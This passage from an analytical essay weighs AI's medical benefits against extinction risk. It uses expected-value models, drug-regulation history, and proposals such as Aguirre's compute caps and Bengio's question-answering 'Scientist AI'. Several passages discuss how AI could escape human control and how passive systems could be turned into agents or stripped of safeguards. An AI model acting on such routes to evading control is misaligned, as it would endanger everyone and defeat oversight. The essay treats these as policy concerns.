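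Regulators may still be too cautious because of how the public judges them. Newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, but people who die waiting for a good one go unnoticed, in what FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls an "invisible graveyard". Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call the 1962 law a worse tragedy than thalidomide because of "six decades of lost lives".

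This history shows that caution can cause many deaths that nobody notices, and that those deaths should count in deciding whether to delay, but it doesn't show that speed is right for AI. A bad drug harms some of the people who take it, and the company can then withdraw it, but there would be no chance to correct a mistake with AI that killed everyone.

### Deaths from haste

In reply, Fortune also asked about the lives that AI might end. Anyone who counts the deaths that faster AI could have prevented must also count the deaths expected from a catastrophe that faster AI makes more likely.

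Suppose the factory would save one patient but has a 0.05% chance of exploding and killing 1,000 neighbours. The expected loss is half a life, so the official should leave the factory open if we simply compare expected lives saved and lost, as in the break-even calculations for delay.

Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die can't simply count deaths. If the factory explodes, its owners will have killed the neighbours, or done something close to killing them, whereas the official only prevented a rescue. If each death from an explosion counts three times as much as a death from the disease, the weighted loss is 1.5 lives, which makes the risk too high. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore favours caution. Without it, both kinds of death count equally, so neither view supports counting only the deaths from delay.

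AI developers who impose only a risk of death can still be killers if people die. Someone who poisons another person's food is a killer if the victim dies, even if the victim had a 20% chance of surviving. It is harder to say how far people who build an AI are responsible for what it does on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard argues that this depends partly on conventions that societies have yet to establish.

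### Who agreed to the risk

Even if the factory's expected benefits exceeded its expected harms, the neighbours could object that nobody had asked them. Critics of AI companies similarly ask who gave the companies the right to risk eight billion lives. A popular comparison is with an aeroplane that half of its engineers say has a 10% chance of crashing. Hardly anyone would board it for an ordinary trip. Some might if it were going to a world without disease or poverty, but people who would refuse the flight cannot opt out of the risk from AI.

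Quinn's theory of rights explains why the lack of choice matters. If others may kill a person whenever they stand to gain more than that person loses, the person's body in effect belongs to the community. A developer who says that the expected benefits to humanity outweigh the risk has not answered this objection.

One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that many religious and socially conservative people find the prospect of superintelligence and biological immortality repellent, perhaps almost as repellent as the end of humanity.

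The dying can complain that nobody asked them about a pause either. The patient never agreed to let the official stop her cure. When campaigners called for a moratorium on AI development, someone on Twitter objected that people with terminal illnesses could not wait. Neither going ahead nor pausing has everyone's consent, so unanimous consent can't be a requirement.

The patient's complaint is nevertheless weaker than the neighbours'. If the cure were dangerous only to her, she could accept the danger, and the official should let her. Gieringer proposed that the FDA treat drugs in general this way, warning patients about new medicines but leaving them free to decide whether to take them. But she can't accept a danger on her neighbours' behalf. Closing the factory leaves her with a disease she already had, while an explosion would kill people who were in no danger before.

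Imposing the risk therefore requires a stronger justification than imposing the delay, but how much stronger depends on the size of the risk. People impose small risks on one another whenever they drive, and nobody thinks they need every pedestrian's permission. A risk of several per cent that everyone dies is far larger than the risks people accept in this way.

### Accepting the cost and slowing down anyway

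*The Costs of Caution*, an essay from the website Planned Obsolescence, responds to the objection from Twitter and accepts most of it. Five million families a year bury a child under five. Tens of thousands of people now work on problems such as vaccines, cancer and ageing, and advanced AI could add hundreds of millions of researchers more capable than any human. A cure for cancer that would otherwise have come in 2200 might then come within years.

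The writer has hoped since age fifteen that science would advance fast enough for their grandparents to see great-great-grandchildren marry. The grandparents are now in their nineties, and faster AI may be their best chance of living more than a few more years. The writer still wants AI development to slow down, because humanity could not recover from the worst outcome and researchers might learn how to avoid it if they had more time. One reader, who had thought about the question while his wife was dying, reached the same conclusion.

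This position is consistent, and it is more honest than assuming a pause does no harm, but it depends on using the time well. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably hold AI back a good deal, despite the losses to people alive today. It also argues that the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries.

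## Whether narrow scientific AI could deliver the medical gains

Slowing general AI causes deaths only if nothing else would have prevented them. If specialised AI, like the kind that predicts protein structures, can find the same cures, then longer life is no reason to accept the risks of general AI. A society deciding whether to take those risks should count only the medical gains it couldn't get without general AI.

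In Jones's formula, the future without AI has a mortality rate of 1%. Suppose instead that narrow AI would cut the rate to 0.7% with no risk of extinction, and that general AI would cut it to 0.5%. With γ at 2 and growth of 2%, the future with narrow AI alone is worth

7 / 0.017 − 1 / 0.037 = 411.76 − 27.03 = 384.7

The future with general AI is still worth 458.0, so the cutoff is 16% (1 − 384.7/458.0) instead of 29%. Jones does not report this case, but it and the others below follow from his formula.

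| Mortality with narrow AI alone | Share of the medical gain | Cutoff for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | None | 29.0% |
| 0.9% | 20% | 25.2% |
| 0.8% | 40% | 20.8% |
| 0.7% | 60% | 16.0% |
| 0.6% | 80% | 10.5% |
| 0.5% | All | 4.3% |

Narrow AI might also produce the same medicine as general AI, but later. If general AI halves mortality immediately and narrow AI takes 30 years to do the same, the cutoff is 15%. If general AI's medicine takes 10 years to arrive, the cutoff falls to 11%.

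### Where the proposals draw the line

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for stopping short of general AI. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He would allow a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a program that only answers questions, which can be general and intelligent but is not autonomous. He calls such systems tools.

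Under Aguirre's plan, developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Governments would also cap all the computing that goes into a model's output at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the speed at which the model runs at 10²⁰ operations a second.

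The caps would need to fall over time. Aguirre cites research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If it fell as fast for the strongest general models, developers could match a 10²⁷-operation model five years later with about a hundredth of the computing.

In *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, he argues that biologists, chemists and medical researchers would achieve a great deal with powerful tools. He admits curing every disease would take longer this way, and calls that "a real cost". But he thinks almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until it could build general AI safely, whereas a failed rush could kill everyone. "Almost everyone" is fair for a wait of ten years, in which about 8% of people now alive would die, but not for a wait of several decades.

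Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the institute with Aguirre and others, has worked on how to keep such tools under control. Aguirre lists him among the researchers who want to prove mathematically that a program has some property, for example that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, but doing it for a large AI system is far more ambitious.

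In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that could be general and highly intelligent but would have no goals and could act only by answering questions. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world to escape human control, and that removing any one of these should prevent most disasters caused by loss of control. Scientist AI would form theories that explain what people have observed and estimate how likely different answers are to be true.

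In medical research, Scientist AI would give each competing theory a probability and propose the experiment most likely to tell the theories apart. People would run the experiment and add the results to the data. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. An experiment with a 90% chance of a positive result under one theory and 10% under the other provides 0.53 bits of information on average. An experiment with chances of 60% and 40% provides only 0.03 bits, so the first is far more useful. Bengio and colleagues think narrow versions of the system might often be enough, because most research stays within one field.

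Scientist AI is still a research plan. Bengio and colleagues say that the training methods they favour have worked only for short theories in particular fields, and that nobody has yet shown how to scale them. A user could also turn the finished system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. Aguirre similarly worries that a very capable general system may be hard to keep passive. Both proposals therefore depend on controlling how people use the systems as well as how developers build them.

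Proposed bans on superintelligence differ in how much they would restrict medical AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Medical tools would need no exemption, because the prohibition covers only superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a much wider ban, which Bostrom describes as covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The restrictions on infrastructure and research could also hold back medical AI unless governments made exceptions.

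### What AlphaFold changed

Bengio and colleagues note that the best-known success of narrow scientific AI is predicting how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Finding a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug-like molecules.

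None of this took much computing by today's standards. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, using fewer than 10²² operations. Aguirre's cap is at least 100,000 times higher.

AlphaFold helps drug research mainly at the start of a project. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, so chemists who know the pocket's shape can design molecules to fit it instead of testing thousands to see which ones bind. In 2023 Insilico Medicine and academic partners reported a search for a molecule that binds to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. Nobody had determined the protein's structure by experiment, but using AlphaFold's prediction, the team found a molecule within 30 days after making only seven compounds. It bound weakly, so it was only a starting point for designing a drug.

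Scientists cannot tell from a protein's shape whether the protein causes a disease, whether blocking it would help patients, or whether a drug would damage the liver. Many drugs fail in phase 2 because they don't work well enough, and knowing the target's shape more precisely does little to prevent that. Scientists already knew the shape of rentosertib's target. The harder question was whether blocking it would help people with scarred lungs, and scientists can only answer that with trials.

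AlphaFold also had advantages that most medical problems lack. DeepMind had a precise question, roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades, and a regular contest that tested predictions against unpublished results. Research on ageing has nothing comparable, not even an agreed way to measure progress. AlphaFold is good evidence that narrow AI can solve a well-defined problem with plenty of data, but weaker evidence that it could halve mortality.

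### Whether medicine needs general AI

Medical research involves much more than prediction. Someone has to choose the problem, connect findings from different fields, plan the experiments and notice when a result makes no sense. Amodei expects a century of progress in a decade because he imagines AI that does all of this.

General models have begun to do some biomedical research. In 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described a "virtual lab" in which copies of a general language model played scientists with different specialities, while a person gave occasional guidance. The models used AlphaFold and other specialised programs to design 92 nanobodies (small antibodies) against the virus that causes COVID-19. In laboratory tests, two bound better to recent variants. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to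 an automated laboratory. Over six rounds of experiments, GPT-5 proposed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%.

Neither experiment produced a medicine, but both suggest that general reasoning makes narrow tools more useful. They do not show that medicine needs superintelligence, since the models they used were already in public use and companies have since released much stronger ones. If existing general models can do much of the planning, their contribution, like AlphaFold's, counts among the gains available without the gamble, which lowers the cutoff for building something more powerful.

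*Engineering the future* suggests combining limited AI systems with ordinary software to get breadth without a single powerful agent, so that people can follow what each part does. This would be slower than letting an AI run the whole project. But finding the drug accounts for only about a fifth of the time in the main stages of rentosertib's development, so even if human oversight doubled that part, the whole process would take about a fifth longer. The delay would matter more if AI could also make trials much shorter.

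Another argument for general AI is that it brings in most of the AI companies' revenue, which funds chips, data centres and research that medical AI also uses. AlphaFold, for example, relies on attention, a technique that researchers first developed for machine translation. Medical AI may not need the largest data centres, though. ESM3, a very large protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a thousandth of the proposed cap. Aguirre also expects companies facing a cap to spend more on making smaller models better and more specialised.

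A participant in an online debate suggested funding longevity research directly. The participant estimated that the AI industry spends about $200 billion a year on research, while the world spends far less than $10 billion on longevity, and argued that spending the $200 billion on longevity instead would probably do at least as much for medicine, with virtually no risk of extinction. Someone else replied that AI would be a much better investment even if the only aim were to solve ageing, because humanity is not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand.

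Neither of them offered evidence. With twenty times the funding, the field would soon run short of trained scientists, and most of the $200 billion is investors' money, which a government could not simply redirect. But longevity research could be worthwhile even if it came nowhere near solving ageing. In Jones's formula with γ at 2, cutting mortality by a little over 9% while growth stays at 2% is worth as much as raising growth to 10% with no risk.

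### Tools that can also do harm

Narrow AI can be dangerous too, because software that helps to find medicines could also help to find poisons. In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that its researchers had changed drug-design software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours the software generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules.

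Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons. They propose that a second copy of the system check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the estimated chance of harm is too high. They add that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. Aguirre would probably regulate even a narrow, passive AI more strictly if it had expert knowledge of virology. He also warns that once a developer releases any model for anyone to modify, people can remove its safeguards.

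In Jones's model, this danger subtracts directly from the medical gain. If narrow AI cut mortality from 1% to 0.7% but misuse added a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, a third of the gain would disappear. Forecasts by the biosecurity specialists in Clancy's study implied that faster science adds a 0.04% yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic, which would cancel about an eighth of the gain. Those forecasts were not about AI tools specifically, so the true figure could be higher.

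Biological tools could be misused, which is a reason to control access to them. A general AI system able to cure diseases would also have the knowledge needed to cause them, so the risk of misuse favours general AI only if it would protect people against pandemics better than narrow AI could.

### If mortality fell first

Bostrom considers a case in which death rates fall before anyone launches superintelligence, whether through narrower AI or ordinary medicine. People could then reasonably wait much longer for a safer launch, because fewer of them would die in the meantime. They could also wait longer if they only expected death rates to fall.

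Suppose everyone knew that within five years medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years would mean five years at today's risk of death and 45 at a tenth of it, or about 5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years' worth of the present risk. Bostrom considers that a small risk to accept for 50 years of safety work.

He also calculates the best waiting time if mortality falls to about 0.07% a year, the level he expects after a successful launch. In the example below, general AI is available now, and safety work goes very fast for nearly four months, fairly fast for another year, and then slowly. The first two columns of waiting times use a discount rate of 3%, and the last uses 1.5%.

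| Risk of launching now | Mortality stays as it is, 3% | Mortality falls first, 3% | Mortality falls first, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

At a 3% discount rate, lower mortality makes little difference to the length of the wait unless the risk is high. Bostrom's reasons are that most of the safety progress comes early and that people who discount at 3% are impatient even if they are unlikely to die. The discount rate plus the mortality rate roughly measures how much is lost by waiting a year. The fall in mortality lowers that sum from 5.5% to about 3.1% at a 3% discount rate, and from 4.0% to about 1.6% at a 1.5% rate. The last column combines lower mortality with more patience, so its longer waits are not due to the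 medicine alone.

The risk can still be large after a long wait. If it starts at 50%, these rates of safety progress bring it down to 26% after 1.3 years, 20% after 6.3 years and 17% after 14.9 years. If general AI is still 20 years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year until then, much of it is gone before anyone has to choose how long to wait. In that example, with a 3% discount rate, the best wait once general AI exists is 3.6 months whether or not mortality falls.

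Bostrom doubts that medical advances made without general AI will cut deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass trials and then spread around the world. He thinks death rates are more likely to rise as general AI approaches, for example because of new biological weapons, drone swarms or a major war.

Readers objected that Bostrom says a medical breakthrough could greatly change the best launch date but hardly examines how likely one is. One complained that he models safety progress in detail yet treats other routes to longer life as a side case. Another called the choice between superintelligence and little progress a false dichotomy, arguing that AI tools without much autonomy could bring large benefits and help people make wiser decisions about later risks. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer and that AI short of superintelligence might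 speed it up, which he saw as a further reason to hold any pause as late as possible. He gave no probability.

His choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the chance, p, that people would get equally long and good lives just as soon without superintelligence. Including it multiplies the cutoff by (1 − p). If p is 10%, the undiscounted cutoff falls from 97% to 87%, and the cutoff at a 3% discount rate falls from 44% to 40%. If p is 50%, both cutoffs fall by half. The case for waiting is stronger than this suggests, because people could see whether treatments developed without superintelligence worked before deciding whether to launch.

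The expert panel forecast an American life expectancy of only 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow, which suggests that p is low if it refers to a complete halt to ageing. But the panel forecast only 95 if progress is rapid, so anyone who relies on these forecasts to doubt narrow AI should also doubt that superintelligence would bring 1,400 years of life.
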